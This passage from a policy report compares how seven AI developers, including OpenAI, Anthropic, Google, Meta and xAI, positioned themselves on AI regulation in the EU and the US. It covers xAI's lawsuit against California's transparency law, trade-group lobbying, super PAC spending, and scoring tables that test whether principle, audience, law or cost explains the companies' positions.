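In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief there supporting greater transparency, as it explains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

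The lawsuit is consistent with xAI's refusal to sign the Transparency chapter. It is harder to reconcile with the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires of every provider. xAI can't use the US Constitution to challenge a European statute, so it could comply in Europe and sue in California without contradicting itself. But its trade secrets claim is factual, and competitors in California can read a summary published for Europeans. If xAI publishes one with similar detail, it will be harder to argue that California's version would destroy its trade secrets. Its best defence would be that the two summaries reveal different things.

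xAI's lawsuit objected to the disclosure rule itself, not to the level of government that made it, since its arguments about free speech and taking property without compensation would also apply to a federal law. The suit is therefore not evidence that xAI wants federal preemption. It also doesn't show xAI's position on fair use, because a company can be free to train on a work and still have to disclose that it did.

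xAI took no public position in 2025 that the Future of Life Institute could find on preemption, the moratorium's central issue. There is also no statement from the company that year on whether American law should require safety frameworks or outside testing, how far fair use should extend, or what penalties developers should face. Musk's post on SB 1047 came too early to fill these gaps. In May 2026 xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models, along with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, MeriTalk reports, but a voluntary agreement made then says little about its views in 2025.

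### Meta and xAI on the six matched questions

The scores below again use only positions from 2025. Meta's refusal counts as neutral on the subjects the Code covers, because Kaplan did not say which of its measures he opposed.

| Question | Meta: EU | Meta: US | Meta: result | xAI: EU | xAI: US | xAI: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0 | blank | No evidence | +1 | blank | No evidence |
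| Disclosure | 0 | blank | No evidence | −1 | −1 | Agreement |
| Outside testing | 0 | blank | No evidence | 0 | blank | No evidence |
| Copyright | 0 | −1 | Explained by law | −1 | blank | No evidence |
| Penalties | blank | blank | No evidence | blank | blank | No evidence |
| One rule-maker | blank | +1 | No evidence | blank | +0 | No evidence |

Neither Platformer nor the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's submission took a position on compulsory safety frameworks, disclosure or outside testing, so the US cells for those topics are blank. The table omits Meta's opposition to SB 1047 because it dates from 2024, and omits its trade groups' opposition to the RAISE Act in 2025 because that was not the company's own statement.

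That leaves Meta with one scored pair, on copyright, and a gap of 1. The difference between the EU's opt-outs and American fair use could explain that gap. If Meta's refusal to sign were counted as opposition to everything in the Code, its EU score would be −1 and the gap would disappear, making Meta look perfectly consistent. Because the result depends so heavily on this scoring choice, it is weaker evidence than Meta's matching statements about open models. Those statements fall outside the six questions because the EU had no counterpart to American export controls.

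xAI scores +1 on safety frameworks in Europe because it praised the part of the law that promotes safety, and a framework is the core of the chapter it signed. It did not mention outside testing. Its zero under one rule-maker reflects a lawsuit against a state law that leaves open who should write the rules instead.

xAI has only one scored pair, on disclosure, where its EU and US positions agree (a gap of 0). The score compares a vague objection in the EU with a detailed one in the US. The objections also concern somewhat different rules, since most of the documentation under the Code is confidential, while AB 2013 requires publication. But xAI's EU complaint covered the AI Act as well as the Code, and the Act does require a public summary. Counting Musk's 2024 post as evidence of xAI's position would add a second agreement, on safety frameworks, and leave the average gap at zero.

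## Positions taken through trade groups, coalitions and campaign money

Companies can pursue some of their policy goals through trade groups. A trade group can attack a bill while its members stay on good terms with legislators, and no single member has to defend the group's harshest criticism. Campaign money can be even harder to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of it went to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

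A company's own statements can understate what it wants. The Future of Life Institute cites no statement by Meta on New York's RAISE Act, yet at least four groups that Meta belongs to opposed the bill. But it would also be a mistake to hold a company responsible for every letter its associations send.

### A rule for attributing a group's position

What matters is the closest documented tie between the company and the particular position.

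| Tie | What it looks like | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated endorsement | The company signs the group's letter, sends it to officials or adopts its request | As the company's own position |
| Board seat or funding | An executive helps run the group, or the company pays for its work | As supporting evidence, noted beside the score but not included in it |
| Membership only | The company is on the group's list of members | As a reason to look for the company's own statement |
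| Public dissent | The company rejects the position | Ignore the group's position for this member and score the dissent instead |

A developer's public dissent from a group's position overrides its other ties to the group, but only if the dissent addresses that position. Meta says on its political engagement page that membership "should not be viewed as an endorsement of any particular organisation or policy". Because this disclaimer covers every group and letter, it is not evidence that Meta disagrees with any particular one.

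Meta and Microsoft both appear on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. The list also covers the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let companies apply for relief from federal rules. This is one of the few signs of what Microsoft wanted from American AI policy. But Microsoft endorsed a package, and the list doesn't show which parts the company cared about, so its American scores are blank.

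### AI Progress on copyright

AI Progress (2025), a coalition that defends existing American copyright law, responded on 14 March to the White House's request for ideas. It named eight members: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the seven large American developers, only xAI was not listed.

The coalition argued that training is a fair use because a model learns patterns from works without reproducing their expression or replacing them in the market, and it wanted policymakers to affirm this. It opposed a statutory licence, which would permit training in return for set payments, because someone would have to administer royalties for billions of works. It also asked the administration to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose or give access to "AI-related intellectual property, such as source code, algorithms, and datasets".

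OpenAI, Google and Meta had all defended fair use in their own submissions, so the filing does not change the assessment of their positions. It is more informative about the three members whose views on American copyright are otherwise unknown.

Anthropic's own submission, eight days earlier, did not mention copyright. The omission seems less likely to reflect indifference, since a coalition it belonged to was arguing the issue. Anthropic's score stays blank under the rule because it was a named member of the coalition but did not separately sign or adopt the filing. If the filing had counted as its own position, Anthropic would have gained a fourth scored pair, with a gap of 1 because opt-outs differ from fair use. Its average gap would have risen from 0.33 to 0.5, the same as OpenAI's. Microsoft and Amazon would each have gained their first scored pair, also with a gap of 1.

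The request about disclosure is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic itself told the White House. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test models quickly, and a ban on compelled access could hinder this if "intellectual property" includes the model. Anthropic may have accepted a clause it would not have written. However, the filing doesn't contradict Anthropic's later support for public safety reports, because those cover tests and safeguards, not the contents of datasets.

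xAI's absence from the coalition isn't evidence that it disagreed. Its lawsuit against California's training-data law made much the same objection.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

New York's bill drew organised opposition before and after the legislature passed it. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter of 12 May from eight groups and one policy researcher, objects to the yearly independent audits then in the bill, to developers' liability for what third parties do with a model, and to New York becoming in effect a national regulator. The AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source developers, warned on 10 June of a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state.

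On 17 June two trade associations asked Governor Hochul to veto New York Senate Bill S6953B. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) objected mainly to liability for uses that developers can't control. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), NetChoice made a similar objection and added that the bill would contribute to a patchwork of state rules. The next day Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said the bill would burden start-ups.

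The Future of Life Institute counts some of this as Meta's opposition "through multiple affiliated groups", but says only that CCIA and Tech:NYC have ties to Google DeepMind. The evidence differs a good deal between the companies.

Meta has the closest ties to these groups. It lists CCIA, NetChoice, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance among its memberships, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as a co-founder of Tech:NYC. Tech:NYC also announced that Meta's head of product had joined its board. Meta had for years made the same argument about open models as the AI Alliance, which had also joined Meta in asking the White House to avoid export controls on such models. Meta also spent its own money on lobbying in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like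 the RAISE Act.

This evidence changes the reading of Meta's position from unknown to probably opposed, but the position still can't be scored because none of the evidence shows which duties Meta objected to. Scoring Meta at −1 in the US on safety frameworks and outside testing would give it three pairs instead of one, each with a gap of 1, so its average wouldn't change.

The campaign changes little for Google, which had already made CCIA's complaint about liability to the White House in its own name. Google's American scores reflect that complaint. Tech:NYC's leadership page lists a Microsoft vice president on its board, but Tech:NYC had expanded the board to 60 members, so one seat is poor evidence of Microsoft's view of a single bill.

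Tech:NYC had opposed the June text but not every state law on AI safety, so a group's opposition to one bill should be read narrowly. When Hochul signed the amended version in December, Tech:NYC called the law's alignment with California's statute "a positive step". Its members may have had little to lose from this change of tone, since large developers were about to come under California's law anyway.

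### Lobbying on the Code in Brussels

Eight trade groups also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that the experts' draft of the Code went beyond the AI Act. Google and Meta made the same objection in their own names, so the groups' complaint adds no information about either company's position.

The objection that the drafters had exceeded the Act could have mattered for Amazon, whose signature is the main evidence of its European position. But even if we attribute the objection to Amazon, it doesn't show which of the six matched questions the company cared about.

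In February, Google's German subsidiary sent the digital ministry a joint paper that is a better test of the rule. Google endorsed the paper by sending it, despite its disclaimer. One sentence also appears in Microsoft's own paper, but that doesn't make the rest Microsoft's position, and Microsoft had in any case stated its main objections separately.

When he announced Meta's refusal, Kaplan also cited the European companies' "Stop the Clock" letter to support his case. This came close to endorsing the letter's request for a delay, but wanting a law postponed is different from wanting a particular duty removed, so Meta's scores again stay the same.

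### Whether membership proves anything

Membership in a broad trade association proves little about a company's positions, because large companies join associations for many reasons. Meta lists well over a hundred, including the Altoona Chamber of Commerce and a trade group for rechargeable batteries. It also works with groups whose views differ too much for anyone to agree with all of them, such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights.

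The objection is much weaker for a coalition like AI Progress, which had eight members and dealt with a single subject. A company that thought training on copyrighted works needed a licence would have had little reason to join. The objection is also weaker when several of a company's groups oppose the same bill and the company itself is lobbying on it, as Meta was in New York. Even then, one can infer only the general direction of the company's view, because the exact wording of a group's position may be a compromise or the work of one insistent member.

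A company can easily say that it disagrees with a group it is associated with, but it may have no reason to until the association becomes embarrassing. OpenAI's association with a political committee reached that point in 2026.

### Political committees and donations

From August 2025, people and companies in the AI industry put large sums into super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table's spending figures for the first two networks come from Citation Needed's trackers, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The figure for Meta's committees comes from The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, and the one for California Leads comes from Wolffe (2026), *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*.

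| Network | Main donors | Aim | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | One federal framework that overrides stricter state rules | $80.8 million raised; $37.3 million spent by late November 2026 |
| Public First | Public First Action, a non-profit that Anthropic has funded, and individual donors | Stronger AI safeguards | $23.3 million spent by late October 2026 |
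| Meta's four committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to AI | $65 million committed |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | Moderate Democrats in California's legislature | $17 million spent on the 2026 elections |

The totals that groups announce can be much larger than those in the trackers. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched with $100 million in backing. By April 2026, the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check the larger figure. Public First Action also said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, Axios reported.

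Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future opposed Bores, Public First backed him, and he lost to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million left.

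Brockman's role made people ask whether Leading the Future spoke for OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represented its views. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the head of Build American AI had told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had provided funding, but OpenAI confirmed that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting.

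An executive's personal donation does not count as the employer's position. If it did, employees' donations would give OpenAI two opposite positions, because seven of its employees gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). A company president does have more say over company policy than a researcher, but counting Brockman's donation would not change OpenAI's score for 2025. Leading the Future campaigned that year for federal preemption of state AI laws, which Lehane had already requested on OpenAI's behalf.

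Build American AI later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, after OpenAI had done so. Leading the Future, which had spent millions against Bores, then came out in favour of the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. The groups may have been following OpenAI, or they may have noticed that opposing safety laws had become unpopular.

Anthropic's donations are easier to attribute because the company made them itself and published its reasons. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) repeated the main demands of its June policy framework. Those demands go beyond what it asked for in 2025, so they don't change the assessment of its positions that year.

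Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of its first gift in federal elections. Many people had expected the gift to pay for campaign advertisements. Neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction limits campaign spending less than it appears to, because a non-profit that has Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action has passed at least $1 million to the network's super PACs.

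Citation Needed also lists $3.15 million under Anthropic's name, but all of it came from Amodei and five employees, according to the individual entries. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million, which the super PAC can spend on campaigns. Under the rule, none of this counts as the company's position.

Meta funded its committees with company money. Announcing one of them in September 2025, its vice president for public policy, Brian Rice, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz reported. Less than three months earlier, the Senate had removed the moratorium. Having failed to get state laws blocked in Washington, Meta set out to influence the people who write them, as Constantelos's research on vetoes and lobbying would lead one to expect. The spending confirms that Meta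 disliked differing state rules and was willing to pay to prevent them, but it doesn't show whether Meta would have accepted a federal safety framework.

Google's contribution to California Leads is much harder to interpret. In one primary for the state assembly, interest groups spent $9.2 million to help Mark Pulido, a city councillor, against the labour leader Ada Briceño. Wolffe found that most of the money came from Meta, Google, Airbnb and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Donors with such different businesses can agree on a candidate without agreeing on AI, so Google's spending there is weak evidence of which AI rules it wanted.

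## Whether principle, audience, law or cost best explains the pattern

Seven companies and six questions give 42 possible comparisons between a European and an American position. Only 14 have a score on both sides. In the other 28, the company took no recorded position in at least one place, and trade groups' letters and campaign donations did not fill any of those gaps.

### Agreement and conflict across the seven companies

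The table below is this report's own calculation from each company's scores. Each cell first gives the result when signing the Code counts as neutral, unless the company's stated reasons support a different score. An arrow shows how the result changes if signing counts as support for everything the company signed and Meta's refusal counts as opposition. "Law" means the law in force explains the difference, and a dash means there is no evidence.

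| Company | Safety framework | Disclosure | Outside testing | Copyright | Penalties | One rule-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Law → conflict | – | Agreement | Law | – | Agreement |
| Anthropic | Agreement | Agreement | Law → agreement | – | – | – |
| Google | Law → conflict | Agreement → conflict | Law → agreement | Agreement → law | Agreement | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | – |
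| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | Law → agreement | – | – |
| xAI | – | Agreement | – | – | – | – |

If signatures count as neutral, eight pairs agree, the law explains six differences, and none conflict. If they count as support, nine pairs agree, the law explains two differences, and three conflict. The conflicts are in OpenAI's positions on safety frameworks and Google's positions on safety frameworks and disclosure. All three conflicts come from treating a choice about compliance as a policy preference.

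| Company | Scored pairs | Agreeing, signature as neutral | Agreeing, signature as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 (67%) | 3 (100%) |
| Google | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Meta | 1 | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |
| xAI | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 0 | – | – |

Seven of the 14 results are the same on both readings. Six are agreements: OpenAI on outside testing and on having one rule-maker, Anthropic on safety frameworks and disclosure, Google on penalties, and xAI on disclosure. All six rest on what the companies said or argued in court, not on their signatures alone. The seventh is OpenAI on copyright, where the difference between opt-outs and fair use explains the gap on both readings.

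Anthropic has a higher share than OpenAI and Google on both readings, but Google is ahead of OpenAI on one and behind it on the other. A single pair changes Google's share by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 33. Meta's share goes from 0% to 100% on one pair, so it is not a useful measure of Meta's consistency.

Even the neutral reading depends on some judgments that could go either way, such as whether OpenAI's praise for safety frameworks amounts to support for a legal duty. Finding no conflicts means only that the 2025 documents do not firmly establish a reversal of position.

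The six differences that the law explains also call for some caution, because the European score is zero in every one, so what the company wanted from European law is unknown. On copyright, the legal explanation at least rests on two specific doctrines. On frameworks and testing, the explanation is that the AI Act already bound the company, which would be true whether the company welcomed the duty or hated it. Choosing between explanations requires cases in which they predict different things.

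### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What should change a company's position | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed principle | New evidence about the risk or about how well a rule works | The company drops the position when it becomes expensive or unpopular |
| Audience-dependence | A new listener, while the rule and the circumstances stay the same | The company makes the same case to a listener who will dislike it |
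| Jurisdiction-dependence | A different law already in force | Companies under the same law choose differently |
| Cost | A change in what compliance would add to the company's existing work | The company rejects a rule it already meets, or backs one that would burden it more than its rivals |

Cost is a more useful explanation when it is defined narrowly, so that a company is expected to back rules it already meets and resist new ones. Evidence could show that this is wrong. A broader definition also counts legal exposure, lost freedom and damage to reputation, and could be made to fit any decision.

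Principle and cost are also hard to tell apart when a company already does what it believes in. Anthropic had a safety policy before it asked for laws requiring one, so either its belief in such policies or the low cost of complying would explain the request.

### OpenAI's changing use of the Code

OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025 and the public account it published the next day come close to a controlled test of the audience's effect, because the intended readers changed while the law and OpenAI's obligations did not. The public account opened with a warning about some 1,000 bills in state legislatures and reversed the order of the two frameworks, but it made the same request as Lehane's letter, so the change of audience affected only the emphasis.

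The difference was larger in October, when Lehane warned the White House about burdensome international rules. Audience-dependence can explain why OpenAI went from describing Europe as a model to describing it as a threat, but jurisdiction-dependence can't, because the Code had not changed since August. Newsom's signing of SB 53 in the meantime complicates this explanation, because OpenAI no longer had a pending bill for the Code to replace.

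Cost better explains the request itself, which was for relief from state law on all three occasions. A company that believed Congress should regulate frontier models would have made the same request each time, but it would be unlikely to offer California a European framework instead. If the company wanted to avoid new duties, it would be happy with any framework it had already joined.

### Google's constant objections and Anthropic's changing vocabulary

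Google is the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers changed their positions to suit their audience, because it raised the same objections in Europe and Washington. Differences in law between jurisdictions explain why Google signed the Code, but not why it kept objecting.

It is harder to say whether Google objected out of principle or because of cost, since each objection protected something valuable to the company. Its proposed remedy fits the narrow cost explanation almost exactly. In March 2025 Google suggested that governments encourage model cards and technical reports, short public documents about a model that it described as "already an industry norm". Cost also fits Google's change of mind about audits in 2026, but models had become more dangerous by then, and a principled company should respond to that kind of evidence.

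Anthropic changed its wording more than its requests. It made matching requests for transparency in Europe and Washington in July 2025, which rules out a strong dependence on audience for that period. Low cost could still explain those requests, since Anthropic already published a safety policy. Its opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of principle because it carried some commercial risk, but the weaker bill it circulated privately in 2026 is evidence against a fixed principle.

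### Meta and xAI under the same law

Meta and xAI announced different decisions within two weeks of each other, although both faced the same law, regulator and text. Neither the law nor the immediate audience can explain the difference.

The narrow cost explanation also fits these choices poorly. Meta refused a safety chapter even though its own policy already contained the chapter's central promise, and xAI signed only the most demanding chapter. Cost can explain these choices only if it is defined more broadly. Meta may have valued its freedom to change a voluntary policy, and xAI may have valued the secrecy and supply of its training data.

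Principle is a reasonable explanation for xAI, given Musk's earlier support for SB 1047, though he has not always sounded like a supporter of safety law. At a G20 innovation summit in September 2026, Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, asked him what foreign governments should do about technology. Musk recommended an environment "relatively free of regulation" and complained that in the EU new things are generally "default illegal", Axios reports. His answer matches xAI's complaint about most of the AI Act but fits less well with xAI's endorsement of the Act's safety provisions. However, he was giving a general answer to an official known to dislike European regulation.

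The five full signatories only partly support the narrow cost explanation. They already followed many of the practices in the Code, but Mowshowitz argued in *The Week in AI Governance* that signing the safety chapter considerably strengthened companies' commitments and that even Anthropic would have to do more. If so, the signatories accepted some new work, which the prospect of a more trusting regulator could have made worthwhile.

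### OpenAI's change of mind in California

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to let it satisfy state law by other means. A year later, under the same governor, it asked the state to make SB 53 stricter. Differences between Brussels and Washington, or between two groups of officials, can't explain this change.

OpenAI's position had begun to change before it cited incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for new rules, so the break-in is probably not the whole explanation. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, called for states to converge on published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. It also supported federal requirements for audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblower protection, and did not mention Hugging Face.

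Lehane warned in the same post that adding more to state laws risked "policy creep" and a patchwork. Five weeks later, OpenAI went against its own advice by asking California to add monitoring of models during training and evaluation. This suggests that the incidents did matter, and new evidence of danger is a good reason to revise a principle. Cost remains a rival explanation, because OpenAI had just introduced new safeguards that needed "meaningful compute", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

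Another bill supports the cost explanation more clearly. In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit when people could sue AI developers over disasters such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would protect only developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI already published reports on its major models, so it could have gained a valuable protection for little extra work.

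Across these cases, cost is the best single explanation of what companies asked for, if it includes more than paperwork. Law best explains their differences on copyright. Audience affected their arguments more than their requests. Principle is the hardest to detect because it so often coincided with a company's interests, but it plausibly helps explain Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter.

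### Why companies carry European rules abroad or resist them

Research on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, describes more generally how law and cost interact. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung extended Anu Bradford's legal scholarship on the effect to the then-proposed AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they offer outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act.

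They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that prediction fully yet, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules.

The de facto effect depends on whether a company can confine its compliance to Europe. It can send a report to the AI Office and no one else. But companies generally train a flagship model once and sell it around the world, so a test or security measure adopted for Europe also protects American users. Similarly, if a developer leaves a newspaper's articles out of the training data to comply with an opt-out under European law, its American customers also get a model trained without them.

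This may be why the companies fought the copyright rules so hard. A European rule is most likely to spread when a company can't confine it to Europe, which is also when the company has the most reason to oppose it. OpenAI came close to saying this in March 2025, when Lehane asked Washington to resist foreign copyright rules.

There is some evidence that the Code affected companies' general safety policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, notes that Google added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks, to its Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to their frameworks in 2025. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but these were active subjects of safety research, and a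 company could have added them without prompting from Europe.

The evidence on transparency is mixed. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories in the index, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens to a model after release. However, there were only five non-signatories (Meta, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney), and they differ from the signatories in many other ways.

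*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found a much smaller gap. Of the 39 models it compared, the 18 from signatories scored 27.6 on average and the rest scored 26.3. Signatories did better on information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but worse on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). The researchers suggest that non-signatories did well in some areas because more of them publish their models' weights, which requires them to document access and architecture.

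Neither comparison shows the effect of signing, because neither measures the same companies before and after they signed. Public disclosure is also a poor test of the Transparency chapter, because most of the documentation it requires is confidential. The results are still evidence against treating a signature as a sign of general openness.

The de jure effect is harder to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies the EU and California as the two jurisdictions with rules on such frameworks. The rules may be similar because legislators in both places wrote existing industry practice into law, rather than because California copied Europe. Developers had been publishing frameworks voluntarily since 2023. That would also help explain why companies found these rules easier to accept than limits on training data.

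In early commentary on the Code, Gross's *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (2025) suggested that it might become a standard for American companies, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that it would be valuable for global governance. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI tried to use the Code to reduce state duties. This was unusual because most discussion of the Brussels effect is about strict rules spreading.

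### The threat of regulatory arbitrage

Companies can argue against regulation by threatening regulatory arbitrage, which usually means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules. In OpenAI's March 2025 submission, Lehane argued that American state laws would give China an advantage because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He did not say that OpenAI would move, so *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for weakening AI rules to win a race, is not quite right to attribute such a threat to the submission.

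The critique has better evidence in OpenAI's response to a British consultation on copyright, where the company wrote that AI development is international and that developers make strategic decisions about where to train their models. The critique also calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. This weakens the idea that American companies compete with rivals who face no rules, though it doesn't answer Lehane's narrower point about who has to obey California's rules.

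The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a company cannot escape it by moving a training run to another country. It would have to withhold the model from European customers. Companies have mostly threatened or described something milder, such as a delay. Nover reports that in February 2025 Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, told an audience in Stockholm that regulation had delayed the company's AI-enabled glasses in Europe. Altman also complained to the Senate about delays. Meta and OpenAI both wanted lighter rules, so they had reason to blame regulation for delays that may have had several causes.

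The decisions on the Code suggest that Europe's market was worth the trouble, since five of the seven companies accepted the whole text.

### American pressure over the Code

The Trump administration opposed the Code while the experts were still writing it. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the European Commission and several European governments a letter against adopting the Code in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, cites people familiar with the letter who said it called the text excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the AI Act.

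The administration's pressure was not entirely independent of the companies. Volpicelli and colleagues also report that in February Kaplan said Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience" in Europe. In March, Google and OpenAI asked Washington to resist foreign rules. There is no evidence that any of these requests produced the letter, but they make it risky to treat the government's campaign as outside pressure on reluctant companies.

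On 30 July, the day Google announced it would sign the Code, Kratsios gave the administration's account of the signatures. In CSIS's transcript of the event, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he says that the EU had American companies "over the barrel of a gun". He argued that they had to sign or face something more stringent and less clearly defined in the Act itself, and that they wanted access to a big market. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*, reports that a former EU policymaker strongly disputed his assessment.

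Kratsios was right that the size of the European market gave the Commission leverage, but wrong to treat signing the Code as a condition of entering it, since Meta could refuse to sign and still sell its models in Europe if it complied with the Act. An article in Tech Policy Press used the same fact to argue for a tougher Code, since the Commission did not need to weaken the text to get signatures from companies that had to comply with the Act anyway.

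American pressure probably had little effect on who signed. An unnamed Commission official working on the Code said in May that American companies were "very proactive" and had not changed their attitude under the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an obvious interest in presenting the process as healthy, but the companies' decisions in July support the same conclusion. Five signed in full while Washington was attacking the Code.

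Meta is the only company whose position on the Code was plausibly influenced by Washington. Kaplan rejected the draft on 4 February, two months before the American letter, so the letter can't have caused his opposition, but he may have felt safer refusing because he expected the administration's support. xAI's decision is harder to connect with Washington, since the administration objected to the whole Code and xAI signed its longest chapter.

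The way the administration criticised the signatures may even have made signing easier. Kratsios blamed the Commission and treated the companies as victims, so a company that signed could present itself to Europeans as cooperative without seeming disloyal to the White House.

Pressure could have affected the text instead. In March, Benifei, the European Parliament negotiator, told Fortune (2025) that he saw pressure from the United States. He thought it "very naive" to believe that concessions would satisfy the administration, and hoped that the drafters would reverse some of their changes. Kroet also reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to take part.

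The companies and their government were asking for a lighter Code at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them influenced a particular change. If their combined pressure made the Code easier to accept, it may have led more American companies to sign, and the administration then complained about those signatures.

On 25 August, after the companies had decided whether to sign the Code, Trump made a harsher threat. He said he would impose additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he said discriminated against American technology. *Digital rules, taxes further strain trade relations* (Powell, 2025) reports that the Commission rejected the charge. The threat gave signatories a reason to leave the Code if they had signed only under European pressure and now expected protection from Washington. None of the American signatories left. However, Trump was threatening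 governments, and a company would have gained little from withdrawing while the Act still applied.

### Asking for different rules in different legal systems

Someone could reject the whole comparison on the grounds that a company may fairly ask for different rules in Europe and America. The AI Act covers many industries at once, while Kratsios told a CSIS audience that the United States should leave medical AI to the medical regulator and vehicles to the transport regulator. American plaintiffs can also seek damages in court. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios in 2026 that the United States often reached "very similar things" to European regulation through court cases.

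A company could sincerely accept fines in Europe and oppose them in California, on the grounds that American courts already give it a reason to be careful. It could also support one regulator for the EU and several for the United States. Because the policy question differs between the two places, a score of +1 in one and −1 in the other would not show bad faith.

This argument rules out reading the averages as a measure of honesty. But a company that defends weaker American safety rules by pointing to lawsuits as the alternative can't also ask legislators to limit those lawsuits. OpenAI asked for liability protection in March 2025 and supported SB 3444 a year later, so it would not be able to use this defence.

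Legal differences also don't excuse contradictory claims of fact, but the 2025 documents contain no clear example of a developer making them. Google came closest when it called parts of the draft Code unworkable before signing a revised text.

A company can describe a law differently to different audiences even when it asks them for the same things. The best example among the seven companies is how OpenAI described European rules in August and October 2025. The evidence would be stronger if Lehane had told the White House that the Code was one of the burdensome regulations he meant, because the two judgements would then be about the same document.

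Private communications can be better evidence than public ones because the same law applies to both. The gap between Anthropic's leaked 2026 draft bill and its public proposal is therefore evidence that the company's position depends on its audience. Anthropic's explanation that the draft was unfinished weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

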